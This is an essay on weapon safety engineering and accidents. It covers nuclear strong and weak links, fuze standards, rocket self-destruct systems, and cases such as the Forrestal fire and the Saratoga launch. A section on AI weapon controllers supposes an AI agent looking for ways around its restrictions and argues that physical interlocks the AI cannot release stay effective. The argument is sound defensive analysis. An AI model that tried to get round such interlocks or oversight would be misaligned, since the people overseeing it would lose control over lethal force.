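As a safeguard, crews kept the nuclear core of early American nuclear weapons apart from the rest of the bomb. They often assembled the weapon aboard the aircraft on the way to the target, according to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998). Until then, a crash could set off the chemical explosive but could not cause a nuclear detonation. As fear of a surprise attack grew, assembly came to seem too slow, and in the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, giving up the safest default state the military ever had. Sealed weapons were also easier to maintain, and missiles could carry them.

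The sealed weapons relied on switches to keep firing signals away from the explosive. Many of these switches had a small motor that ran on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, so a loose wire in a crash could close them. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reports that 25 such switches operated unintentionally between 1961 and 1981, through faulty equipment or human error. Sensors that detected acceleration or air pressure did not solve the problem either, because a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft passes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

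After several bomber crashes in the 1960s, a safety group at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US warheads, tested engineers' assumption that a fire would melt the solder in a weapon and break its circuits. The group found that burned circuit boards could form new connections instead. It filled a "burned board room" with the results to show managers and visiting officials, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Within two years, Sandia had a new safety approach based on the principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

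Isolation means surrounding the parts needed for detonation with a barrier that keeps out any energy that could set them off. A complete barrier would also prevent intentional detonation, so the barrier includes a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks energy until it receives the right signal.

Incompatibility means that the enabling signal must be unlike anything an accident could produce. For example, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) warns designers against using 440-volt, three-phase power as an enabling signal, because commercial power lines commonly carry it. A strong link responds instead to a long pattern of pulses. Engineers choose the pattern so that the odds of a natural source producing it are far below one in a million. Most strong links also lock after a single wrong pulse, so electrical noise cannot produce the pattern through repeated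 attempts.

A US warhead typically has two strong links of different types, each with its own pattern. One requires a signal of human intent, and the other requires a signal that corresponds to the weapon's flight towards a target. Neither a technician pressing the wrong button on the ground nor an aircraft breaking up in the air can supply both. In the W76-1, a warhead for submarine missiles, a separate sensor must also detect the missile's boost before the firing system gets power, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*. Sandia makes these devices from mechanical parts because their behaviour in an accident is highly predictable.

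Inoperability protects against accidents too severe for any barrier to survive. It depends on a weak link, a part the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails early in an accident. In Donnell's example, the weak link is a capacitor that stores the firing energy and fails at about 150°C, while the strong link, the barrier that blocks that energy, holds until about 590°C. A fire hot enough to defeat the strong link would already have permanently disabled the weapon.

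The weak link has to fail before the strong link in every fire, including one that heats only part of the weapon. In some first-generation designs, the capacitor serving as the weak link was not close to the strong link, and Plummer and Greenwood note that a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link first. Later designers tried to put the two together so they would heat at the same rate.

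None of these features needs power, a computer or anyone's attention to keep the weapon safe. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calls such features passive, and contrasts a wall, which only has to stand there, with an air bag, which has to go off at the right moment. By that definition, software that detects and stops mistakes is not passive, because it has to work at the right moment, as an air bag does.

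### How engineers argue for one in a billion

In the 1950s, the US military tried to work out how many accidental nuclear explosions the public would accept. One study assumed that people would tolerate them about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended limiting the yearly chance of one to 1 in 125 for atomic bombs and 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs. Later limits were stricter but hard to compare, because some applied to one weapon and others to the whole stockpile, and some included the chance of a crash while others assumed a crash had already happened.

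Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, settled the matter in 1968 with limits that still apply. Before a weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which has to come before final arming, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be at most:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- one in a million per accident, if the weapon is in a fire, a crash or some other abnormal event.

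A "detonation" here means a nuclear yield above that of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT.

The second limit applies to each accident, so the total risk depends on how many accidents there are. If a force has one weapon accident every ten years, the limit allows one detonation in ten million years. If the force flies armed bombers around the clock and has an accident every year, its weapons can still meet the limit, but the risk of a detonation is ten times as high. A warhead that satisfies the Walske criteria in every readiness state can therefore still be more dangerous in one state than in another.

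Testing cannot confirm these figures. Brewer points out that 700 tests without a failure give only 50% confidence that one layer of protection meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, and only for one set of conditions. A device that fails once in 1,000 times has about an even chance of passing all 700. A limit of one in a million would need about 700,000 tests by the same arithmetic. Many of these tests destroy the hardware, and Donnell adds that no number of tests could cover every possible accident.

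The historical record is only weak evidence of how safe these weapons are. US nuclear weapons were in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. But if each accident had carried a 9% chance of a detonation, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. Some of the early weapons also did not have their nuclear cores inside, so they could not have produced a nuclear detonation.

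Engineers estimate a warhead's overall safety from the failure rates of its separate safety systems. It has at least three, and engineers argue that each fails no more than once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together no more than once in a billion times. For an accident, engineers assume that one system has already been lost, so the chance that the other two both fail is at most one in a million.

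The layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. A single cause could defeat both, just as one reflection can fool two sensors. If 1 in 100 of the events that defeat one layer also defeated the second, the two would fail together about once in 90,000 times instead of once in a million. To avoid shared causes, Sandia gives the layers different materials, mechanisms and types of energy, and sometimes different design teams. Since 1968 it has also had a safety group, with its own funding and managers, to challenge the designers' claims.

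Brewer writes that Sandia "asserts" that its weapons meet the limits, relying on basic physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. Brewer also warns that it is tempting to claim independence without enough technical evidence, and that people are poor at imagining how things can fail. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore better evidence of how carefully engineers designed a warhead than of how often it would go off. The claim is still much stronger than a guess because of the physics, since a capacitor will melt at the same temperature even in an accident that nobody has thought of.

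The "always" half of the always/never requirement is much looser than the "never" half. Officials often set the required reliability of a US warhead at 0.9 or above, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, and tests can check such a figure. Sandia tests about 13 weapons of each type a year, which should give it a 90% chance of finding, within two years, any defect that affects a tenth of the weapons of that type.

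This difference suggests that safety devices need not reduce reliability much. If a warhead works 90% of the time, adding a strong link that jams once in 1,000 times would lower that to 89.9%. The Army objected in the late 1950s that one more switch would make missile warheads less reliable. In 1990, more than 20 years after engineers first recommended the new safety features, only half of the stockpile had them. Cost also contributed to the delay, and some older weapons had no room for strong links.

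### Codes that keep a weapon from the wrong people

Strong links and weak links are meant to prevent accidents. Some nuclear weapons also have use-control codes to stop people who have a weapon but no authority to use it from using it.

Unlike strong links, codes can force a choice between speed and safety. Entering a code takes little time, but waiting for one can take much longer. If a government has 20 minutes to respond to an attack and the code takes five minutes to reach the crew, the wait uses a quarter of the available time. If communications fail, the crew cannot fire at all. Giving crews the code in advance would remove the delay, but the code would then no longer stop a crew from acting alone.

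### Fuzes that arm only after launch

A fuze is the part of a shell, bomb or missile that sets off the explosive, and it must also keep the explosive from going off too early. Fuzes in the First World War mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to exploding by accident. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), designers in the Second World War began to require two separate physical conditions before a fuze could arm.

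The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, a safety standard for fuzes, requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each of which can prevent arming by itself. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one of those conditions must arise after the munition has started to move. When a gun fires a shell, for instance, the sudden acceleration can release one lock and the shell's spin can release another. A dropped shell may hit the ground hard, but it will not spin at thousands of revolutions a minute, so the second lock still prevents arming.

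The fuze must then wait until the munition is far enough away for an explosion not to endanger the people who fired it. It must also be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand. For a shell or missile that leaves a tube, the Department of Defense limits early arming as follows:

| Stage | Highest acceptable rate of early arming |
|---|---|
| Before the arming sequence begins | 1 in 1,000,000 |
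| Before the munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 |
| Before it reaches a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 |

The limit is strictest for the stage that lasts longest. A shell may spend decades in storage, where an explosion could set off others, but only a fraction of a second in the barrel. Arming in the barrel is also less serious than exploding there, for which the limit stays at one in a million. (An army with ten million fuzes could meet the first limit and still expect ten failures, which is one reason why nuclear weapons have a stricter one.)

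NATO has its own fuze standard, STANAG 4187. For a time, US designers had to follow both it and the American standard, MIL-STD-1316, to meet all the requirements. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes a plan to bring NATO's rules into the American standard, which resulted in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017).

These locks add almost nothing to the weapon's response time, because they open during a flight that the munition has to make anyway. Suppose a ship's interceptor needs 12 seconds to reach an incoming missile and arms one second after launch, 300 metres from the ship. It is armed 11 seconds before it needs to be, so the crew has as much time to decide whether to fire as it would without the locks. However, the interceptor cannot destroy anything less than 300 metres from the ship.

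The fuze's safeguards don't protect the people a weapon is fired at. If a crew fires a missile at an airliner by mistake, the missile will still accelerate, reach a safe distance from the launcher and arm as designed. Some weapons have no fuze. Phalanx, for example, fires solid tungsten rounds, so any safeguard has to be in the gun or its controls.

Fuze engineers generally place very little trust in computers. *MIL-STD-1316E* let designers count an action taken to launch the munition as one of the two conditions required for arming, provided that the action irreversibly committed the munition to launching. For the revision, Janow described a stricter rule, under which a fuze could arm only after sensing physical conditions during and after launch. If a computer sent a launch signal by mistake to a missile still in its crate, the fuze would not arm because it would not sense the acceleration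 of a launch.

A computer can report an acceleration that did not happen. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) describes an unacceptable design in which the missile's guidance processor reports to the fuze that it has sensed ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds. Army guidelines, in slides hosted by the defence industry association NDIA, recommend sending the raw sensor data to the fuze so that it can evaluate the data itself. If the guidance computer processes the data first, the computer becomes part of the safety system and is expensive to certify.

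Engineers can calculate the risk of an accident without analysing a complicated program if they assume that the software will fail. Army safety reviewers put the failure probability of software and microprocessors at around 100%, according to Redington. The design can still pass if the software cannot arm the weapon unless another barrier also fails. If that barrier is a mechanical lock that fails once in a million times, the combined risk is 1 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a million, however bad the software is.

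### Rockets that have to destroy themselves

Donnell asked in 2011 whether nuclear safety engineers had given enough thought to what happens after launch, and whether a weapon should destroy itself if it goes off course. Large space rockets already have flight termination systems for this purpose, because they carry enough propellant to devastate a town. These systems usually use explosive charges to split open the rocket's tanks.

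For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched the rocket's track and sent a radio command to destroy it if it strayed. In an autonomous system, an onboard computer compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers loaded before the flight, and fires explosive charges to destroy the rocket if it exceeds them. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

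A warhead in storage is safe if nothing happens, but a rocket heading towards a city is not. The termination system therefore has to stay ready throughout the dangerous part of the flight, and it can fail either by not destroying a dangerous rocket or by destroying a healthy one. In May 2017, safety officials in New Zealand destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes after launch because they had stopped receiving its tracking data. The company later found that a contractor had misconfigured the ground software and that the rocket had been flying normally. An onboard termination computer does not need that radio link, but it can still destroy a healthy rocket if its sensors are wrong.

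Where a failure could seriously endanger the public, US licensing rules require the onboard system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful tests in a row, so rocket engineers, like warhead designers, rely instead on duplicate parts, component tests and analysis.

A rocket's self-destruct system must reliably break up the rocket as well as fire on command. On 20 April 2023, during its first full test flight, SpaceX's Starship lost several engines, then its steering, and began to tumble. The onboard computer correctly ordered its destruction and the charges fired as designed, but they did too little damage to the tanks to break up the rocket quickly. The breakup took about 40 seconds, by Elon Musk's estimate, and a rocket travelling at one kilometre a second could cover 40 kilometres in that time. SpaceX strengthened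 the system, and on the next flight, in November 2023, it destroyed the upper stage after that stage broke a flight rule.

These systems are a useful but narrow precedent for giving a computer sole control of explosives. The computer only has to decide whether a rocket is within limits that people set in advance, and engineers can simulate thousands of failures before the flight. Normally nobody is trying to deceive it, because the rocket's owner wants to know where the rocket is as much as the safety officials do. An air-defence computer has to identify unknown objects, sometimes while their owners are trying to disguise them.

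### When the controller can open the locks

A physical barrier constrains any controller, whether it is a person, a set of written rules or a trained model. Suppose a steel pin blocks a drone's missile, and only someone on the ground can pull the pin out. No output from the drone's AI model can move it. Engineers can therefore show that the missile would stay in place even if the model always tried to fire, without needing to understand the model. This would hold even for an AI agent that looked for ways around its restrictions.

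That argument no longer works if the AI system has the authority to remove the barrier. A strong link opens when it receives a pattern that represents human intent, but it can detect only the pattern. If a computer stores the pattern and is allowed to send it, the pattern is evidence only that the computer sent it. Brewer lists not storing the intent signal in advance as one way to keep safety layers independent, and an AI controller that held the signal would break that rule.

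The second strong link would not help either, because a missile launched by the controller would fly normally and produce the flight conditions that the link requires. The intent signal and the flight conditions are independent safeguards against a fire, which is unlikely to produce either, but a controller that can launch produces both with a single decision. The two locks on a conventional fuze have the same weakness, because firing the shell makes it both accelerate and spin.

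Better locks make little difference if a weapon's controller errs far more often than its locks fail. If the locks fail once in a million years and the controller wrongly orders a launch once in 1,000 years, the weapon will fire wrongly about once in 1,000 years. Making the locks a thousand times better would leave that figure almost unchanged, but halving the controller's mistakes would nearly halve it. This is also true when the controller is a human commander.

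An interlock can restrain an AI controller only if the controller can't release it. A person is the obvious choice to control the interlock if there is time. When there isn't, a separate and much simpler computer could control it, as on a rocket. That computer might block a gun from firing towards a friendly ship or into an airliner's route, or block firing after ten shots until a person approves more. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) discusses "deterministic checkpoints" in its treatment of a system's states and modes. A deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same input, so engineers can work out beforehand what it will block.

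A simple check catches only mistakes that someone has described in advance. It can keep a gun from firing outside a permitted area, but it can't determine whether an aircraft inside that area is hostile. A second AI model could assess that, but if both models were trained on similar examples, they might make the same mistakes. Engineers then couldn't estimate the chance of both failing by multiplying their error rates, as they do for the safety layers of a warhead.

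Fail-safe design is also harder for weapons that defend people. A warhead can have a weak link that disables it in a fire because nobody needs the warhead to work afterward. The Walske criteria define an abnormal environment partly as one in which the weapon no longer has to be reliable. A ship's gun, however, may be most needed just after a missile has hit the ship and started a fire. If damage automatically made the gun safe, the crew could not use it to stop the next missile. Designers can make a gun safe when its barrel points at its own ship, but they have no equally good solution for a gun that has lost one of its sensors during an attack.

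### What software-safety guidance asks of AI

The main US military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, requires engineers to examine software more closely when it has more control and could do more harm. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons calls for stronger safety measures under this standard when an unintended attack could have worse consequences.

The standard sorts software by how much control it has. Software is in category 1 if it controls dangerous hardware and nothing else could detect a mistake and intervene in time. It is in category 2 if it controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in. The same program might therefore belong in category 2 when it defends against slow drones and in category 1 when it defends against fast missiles. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the worst likely accident to set a "level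 of rigor", which NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, describes as the depth and breadth of analysis and checking the software needs.

Category 1 software that could kill people gets the most rigorous treatment. Engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and then test it in depth. This makes sense for software that follows written rules, but an engineer could check every line of a trained model's code, find no errors and still not know which aircraft the model will misidentify.

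In 2021, the Air Force drafted a revised safety standard, MIL-STD-882F. Its cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on AI and machine learning and said that software analysis had long assumed deterministic software (Green, 2023). Green's paper, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, also describes a Navy proposal for 14 tasks that would cover an AI function from its requirements to its testing. Some of the causes of failure that Green lists, such as wrong labels in the training data or a shortage of rare examples, would never appear in a review of the code.

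Revision of the MIL-STD-882E safety standard has moved slowly. A Pentagon working group has been considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. The group made a limited change in September 2023 on preventing harm to civilians and had identified 62 gaps by October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). Publication of MIL-STD-882F still depended on the group's recommendation and senior approval. On 1 May 2026, a supplement for an Air Force test centre, the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), was still using the 2023 edition. The current standard tells engineers to assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, but that instruction does not give them a method for doing so.

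The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends involving testers from the start of development, because developers keep changing a model as they train it. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. These could be very useful for an interlock, for example to prove that no sequence of commands can fire a gun while its safety switch is on. It would be much harder to prove that a model never mistakes an airliner for a missile, because someone would first have to define an airliner in terms of radar signals.

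Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a "claims-based" approach, in which developers state what must be true for a system to be acceptable and support each claim with evidence. Sandia's safety argument for its warheads has much the same form. It is persuasive because its most important claims rest on physics, such as the melting point of a capacitor, whereas claims about an AI model have to rest mainly on tests.

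AI developers can run far more tests than warhead designers, who could never carry out a million trials. A million simulated attacks without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, that a model's error rate is below about three in a million. But that figure applies only to attacks like the simulated ones, and an enemy will look for others. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, observed that operators were finding it increasingly hard to predict how an autonomous weapon would perform against an adversary that adapts. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that extending safety engineering to machine learning remains a significant challenge.

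Some military engineers expect to keep a human override. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar on US Army aviation, sorts AI functions into levels that range from helping a person to making decisions that nobody can override. It anticipated requests to field every level except the last. Keeping an override is sensible if a person has time to use it.

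Better records of failures would help engineers check their estimates. In May 2026, a US House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme to report, track and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities, though many details were still vague, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). If the programme includes near misses as well as accidents, it could reveal dangerous faults before they kill anyone, as happened with nuclear weapons when the 25 switches operated by mistake.

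## Accidents with weapons that were readier than they needed to be

Estimates of a weapon's safety usually assume that its barriers are in place. In several serious accidents, a crew had removed a barrier, often to save time, when nobody had any reason to fire. Official inquiries into most of these cases established fairly precisely what state the weapon was in and what should have prevented the accident.

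### Forrestal: two shortcuts on one rocket

On the morning of 29 July 1967, the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal was preparing its second strike of the day against North Vietnam. An F-4 fighter at the back of the deck carried Zunis, which are unguided rockets fired from a pod under the wing. Its pilot, James Bangert, would not need them until the aircraft reached its target.

Two barriers were supposed to keep the rockets from firing until then. One was a pin that blocked the firing current. The other was the pod's unplugged cable, or "pigtail", which crews were not supposed to connect until just before takeoff. Most people took that to mean on the catapult, where a rocket that fired by accident would fly out to sea, according to The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* (2019).

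Plugging in the cable at the catapult sometimes delayed launches. In a memo dated 8 July, officers responsible for the ship's weapons agreed to let crews plug it in earlier and pull only the pin at the catapult. The captain, John Beling, had to approve this change, but the memo never reached him. To save more time, crews had also started pulling the pins early. Different people supervised the two steps, and the deck crew apparently did not realise that they were bypassing both barriers. Because crews took both shortcuts on the same busy days for the same reason, the two barriers were not independent.

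Bangert, his squadron's armament safety officer, disliked the early connection. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Was it the Radar?*, his crew assured him that it was approved, and he relied on the pin as a backup. A crewman properly tested the circuits for stray voltage, found none and plugged in the cable. The surge came after the test, when Bangert switched from the ship's power to the aircraft's own generators, and a Zuni fired.

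The magazine reports that a weapons loader removed the pin before the engines started, while the Navy's investigators thought the wind had probably blown it out. James Russell, a retired admiral who reviewed the case, found that the switch under the pin was defective and often shorted in tests even with the pin in place. So the pin might not have prevented the accident. An unplugged cable would have prevented it, because the surge would have had no path to the rocket.

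The rocket crossed about 100 feet of deck and tore open another aircraft's fuel tank. The warhead's safeguard kept it from exploding, but burning propellant ignited the fuel. *USS Forrestal Disaster, 29 July 1967* (Cox, 2017) reports that the impact also knocked one or two 1,000-pound bombs into the flames. The bombs were more than ten years old and in such poor condition that the ship's ordnance officer had wanted to throw them overboard. Beling reluctantly kept them because discarding them would have meant cancelling the day's mission.

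The firefighters had trained with newer bombs and expected to have about ten minutes. The first bomb exploded after 94 seconds and killed almost the entire specialist team. The fire killed 134 people, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft.

The sailors on USS Forrestal who plugged in the cables early were following a decision by their own officers, and Naval Safety Command lists flaws in the launcher's design and waivers granted under time pressure among the causes of the fire. The command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* nevertheless includes the lesson that individual sailors can defeat a robust system of controls by ignoring procedures, which is a poor description of this accident.

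The rocket fired at the moment Bangert switched power, and later tests on other F-4s reproduced the surge. Some engineering texts blame the ship's radar instead, which would make shielding the remedy, but neither of the radars that investigators considered was pointing at the aircraft.

The Navy created a board to review the safety of explosive weapons aboard ships, trained whole crews to fight fires and installed systems to wash down flight decks with water or foam. Stewart (2004) reports in *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy Shipboard Damage Control* that half of the first investigation's 62 recommendations concerned damage control. Stewart found that the Navy readily corrected shortages of training and equipment but did not carry out proposals that clashed with its culture and personnel practices.

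In January 1969, hot exhaust from a badly placed aircraft starter set off another Zuni on the carrier USS Enterprise. The fire killed 28 people, but the crew contained it faster than the Forrestal's crew had contained theirs. Cox credits the lessons of the Forrestal and the absence of old, unstable bombs. Two fires are limited evidence, but the reforms seem to have reduced the damage from accidental explosions more reliably than they prevented them.

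### Bombers that stayed in the air

In the 1960s, the United States kept some B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with nuclear weapons aboard, a practice called airborne alert, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The crews had not armed the bombs, but keeping the aircraft at maximum readiness exposed the bombs to structural failures, fires and accidents during mid-air refuelling.

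On 24 January 1961, a B-52's right wing failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One came down by parachute with little damage, and the other broke apart on impact. Wolfgang notes that the conventional explosive did not detonate in either. But the breakup had put the bomb that came down by parachute through several steps of a deliberate drop, including pulling out the rods that started its arming sequence. A Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that one low-voltage switch, still set to safe, had prevented a nuclear explosion. The switch was a motor-driven type that sometimes operated by mistake.

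The second accident happened on 17 January 1966, when a B-52 collided with its tanker while refuelling above Palomares, Spain. Seven of the 11 airmen died. When two of the four bombs hit the ground, their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over a farming village. The Americans shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants, and recovered the last bomb from the sea on 7 April. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, an MIT student paper (Elliott, 2005), puts the cost at about $120 million. A bomber waiting on a runway would not have needed to refuel in the air, so the readiness state itself created the hazard.

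Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire disrupted the power on a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice. Six of the seven crew members survived. The explosives in all four bombs detonated, spreading radioactive material, and the clean-up took four months. The crew had been watching the base's missile-warning radar so that commanders could tell whether it had broken down or an enemy had destroyed it. If the plane had crashed into the radar, the accident might have looked like the start of an attack.

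The barriers against a nuclear explosion held in all three accidents. But the bombs at Palomares and Thule lacked protection against scattering plutonium, because a fire or hard impact could set off their conventional explosive. Elliott argues that the less sensitive explosive in some later warheads would have made both accidents much less severe.

The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, according to Wolfgang. Crews still kept bombers ready on the ground, which was safer but still risky. In December 1964, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident while taxiing on an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

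Goldsboro probably came closer to a nuclear explosion than Palomares or Thule, yet airborne alert continued for another seven years. Unlike Goldsboro, the two later accidents spread contamination widely on an ally's territory, which suggests that the policy depended more on visible and embarrassing harm than on how close an accident had come to disaster. Airborne alert also ended because by 1968 the United States had many missiles in silos and submarines that could survive a first strike, so keeping bombers in the air added less protection than it had in 1961.

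A review of the stockpile in the early to mid-1970s identified three ways to make the weapons safer: ending airborne alert, improving existing weapons or retiring them. Ending airborne alert had been by far the quickest. It lowered readiness within a day, whereas fitting weapons with strong and weak links took decades.

In the 1960s, the Pentagon had code locks installed on the Minuteman, a nuclear missile kept in silos. Elliott reports that Strategic Air Command set every code to 00000000 so that the locks would not slow a launch, and did not activate them until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros. If Elliott's account is true, a count of the missile's safeguards would have included a lock that gave no protection.

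### Drills with live missiles

Shortly after midnight on 2 October 1992, the carrier USS Saratoga fired two Sea Sparrow anti-aircraft missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, about three miles away. The ships were on opposing sides in a NATO exercise in the Aegean. The missiles hit the bridge, killing the destroyer's commander and four other sailors, according to *Lest We Forget* (2009), a Turkish naval blog.

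Both sides were supposed to simulate all their attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error* reported the next day that the rules of the exercise required the Sea Sparrows to stay in their canisters. But the missiles were live and the system was ready to launch them on command, although the exercise needed it to be on standby at most.

Late that night, an officer decided to add a simulated missile attack. Officers woke the missile crew without telling everyone that it was a drill, and some of the crew thought the ship was under attack, according to Pentagon sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say*. The operator of the system that assigns targets then gave the order to "arm and tune", which the crew at the firing consoles understood as an order to prepare live missiles. The officers supervising the drill did not understand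 it that way, so nobody stopped the crew.

The training presentation *command case study saratoga incident*, based partly on the Navy's court of inquiry, lists among the causes the failure to brief that operator and the lack of standard phrases and checklists for firing. It also mentions a low-light television camera that was aboard but not installed. A picture of the target might have given the crew another chance to notice the mistake.

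Schlesinger (1996), in *Aketepe v. United States*, a ruling on the Turkish sailors' lawsuit, recorded that neither deliberate misconduct nor equipment failure had caused the launch. Several people were in the loop, and the missiles did what their operators told them to do. A requirement for human approval prevents launches that people do not intend, but some of these people intended a real launch because they had misunderstood the situation. (The Turkish sailors lost. Black, writing for the appeals court in 1997, held that the case raised a political question that courts could not decide.)

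Standard phrases would have made the misunderstanding less likely, but the Navy's first response was more drastic. It ordered crews to remove parts that Sea Sparrow systems needed to fire, while allowing commanders to keep the system working on ships that needed it for self-defence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy Restricts Missile System* (1992). In effect, the Navy made the safe state the default and required a reason for any higher readiness. The order affected dozens of warships that relied on Sea Sparrow against low-flying missiles, and a ship without those parts could have ended up as helpless as the Stark had been five years earlier.

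A similar accident happened in Taiwan on 1 July 2016. The corvette Chin Chiang was in harbour at the Tsoying naval base, preparing for an inspection. A petty officer practised a launch without the required supervision and with the console in combat mode instead of training mode. The ship fired a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. The missile flew about 75 kilometres and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat that it had located with its own radar, killing the boat's captain and injuring three others.

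A court later convicted three members of the crew. Punishment may make other crews more careful, but one wrong setting on the console would still turn a drill into a launch. Suppose a navy holds 1,000 drills a year and operators choose the wrong mode once in 1,000 drills. If nothing else blocks firing, the navy can expect one accidental launch a year. If crews must also disconnect the missiles before each drill, and forget once in 100 drills, the navy can expect one every 100 years. The second estimate assumes that the two mistakes are independent, but a crew in a hurry may well make both.

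People on the Saratoga used the same words with different meanings. On the Chin Chiang, an operator and a computer were in different modes. A similar mismatch between crew and computer contributed to the 2003 Patriot accident, in which a crew brought its launchers to ready without realising that the computer would then fire. Disconnecting the missiles would have prevented all three launches, but a Patriot battery in a war zone could not stay disconnected for long.

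### A missile that crossed a border

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It had no live warhead and killed nobody. Two days later, India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That August, the Indian Air Force said an inquiry had found deviations from standard procedures, and the government dismissed three officers.

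The Air Force gave more detail when one of them challenged the dismissal in the Delhi High Court. It said that the missiles' combat connectors, which link them to the launcher's firing circuits, had remained plugged in, and that officers who knew this had failed to stop the launcher's commander from carrying out an unsafe act. The missing barrier was therefore much like the one missing on the Forrestal 55 years earlier. The government's first explanation would have led engineers to look for a faulty part.

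Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile, which spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. Radar could not show whether the missile carried a warhead, or whether that warhead was nuclear. India publicly acknowledged the launch only after Pakistan had announced it. Pakistan did not fire back, which was easier because only one missile had come and it had done little damage. If an automated system had been set to fire back at every incoming missile, the maintenance accident might have led to a battle.

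In April 2024, the crew of the Danish frigate Niels Juel activated the booster of a Harpoon anti-ship missile during a test in port and could not deactivate it. The authorities closed part of the Great Belt, a busy strait, until specialists had dealt with the missile later that day. The warhead was inactive, but the missile could have flown several kilometres. Designers usually concentrate on the steps that make a weapon readier, but the steps that make it safe again have to work too.

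Lower readiness would not prevent every accident with live weapons. In March 2025, two South Korean KF-16 fighters dropped eight bombs on the town of Pocheon during a live-fire exercise and injured more than a dozen people. The air force said one pilot had entered the wrong coordinates and missed several chances to check them. The second pilot had the right coordinates but released bombs along with the first. The exercise required live bombs, so the missing safeguard was an independent check on where they would fall. An armed drone that flies to typed-in coordinates needs the same check.

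Armed forces have published much less about accidental firings by armed drones, but this is not evidence that drones are safer. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, and so may publicity, since a small drone that explodes in an empty field attracts less attention than a burning aircraft carrier.

### Why these cases do not give an accident rate

When the Navy suspended Sea Sparrow in 1992, it said it had used the system for more than 17 years without any known accident of this kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths*. A meaningful accident rate would depend on how much time the missiles spent in a state in which they could fire by mistake, rather than how long the system had been in use.

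If 50 ships carried the system throughout, the rate would be one accident per 850 ship-years. If their launchers were ready only a tenth of the time, it would be one per 85 ship-years of readiness. If the danger arose only in drills, and each ship held ten a year, it would be one per 8,500 drills. These rates would support quite different decisions about how ready to keep a launcher, and navies rarely publish the records needed to choose among them. A single accident is also consistent with a true rate more than five times the estimate, or about a fortieth of it.

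Investigators who start work after a disaster can identify the missing safeguard, but they seldom count the earlier times when crews took the same shortcut without harm. The Forrestal's aircraft flew more than 150 sorties in the four days before the fire. If crews had plugged in the cables early for many of those sorties, each uneventful launch would have made the shortcut look safer.

Accident reports also leave out the benefits of readiness. Nobody can show whether airborne alert deterred a Soviet attack, because investigators cannot study an attack that didn't happen. Reading only about weapons that were too ready would also be misleading, since sailors on the Stark died partly because their weapons were not ready enough.

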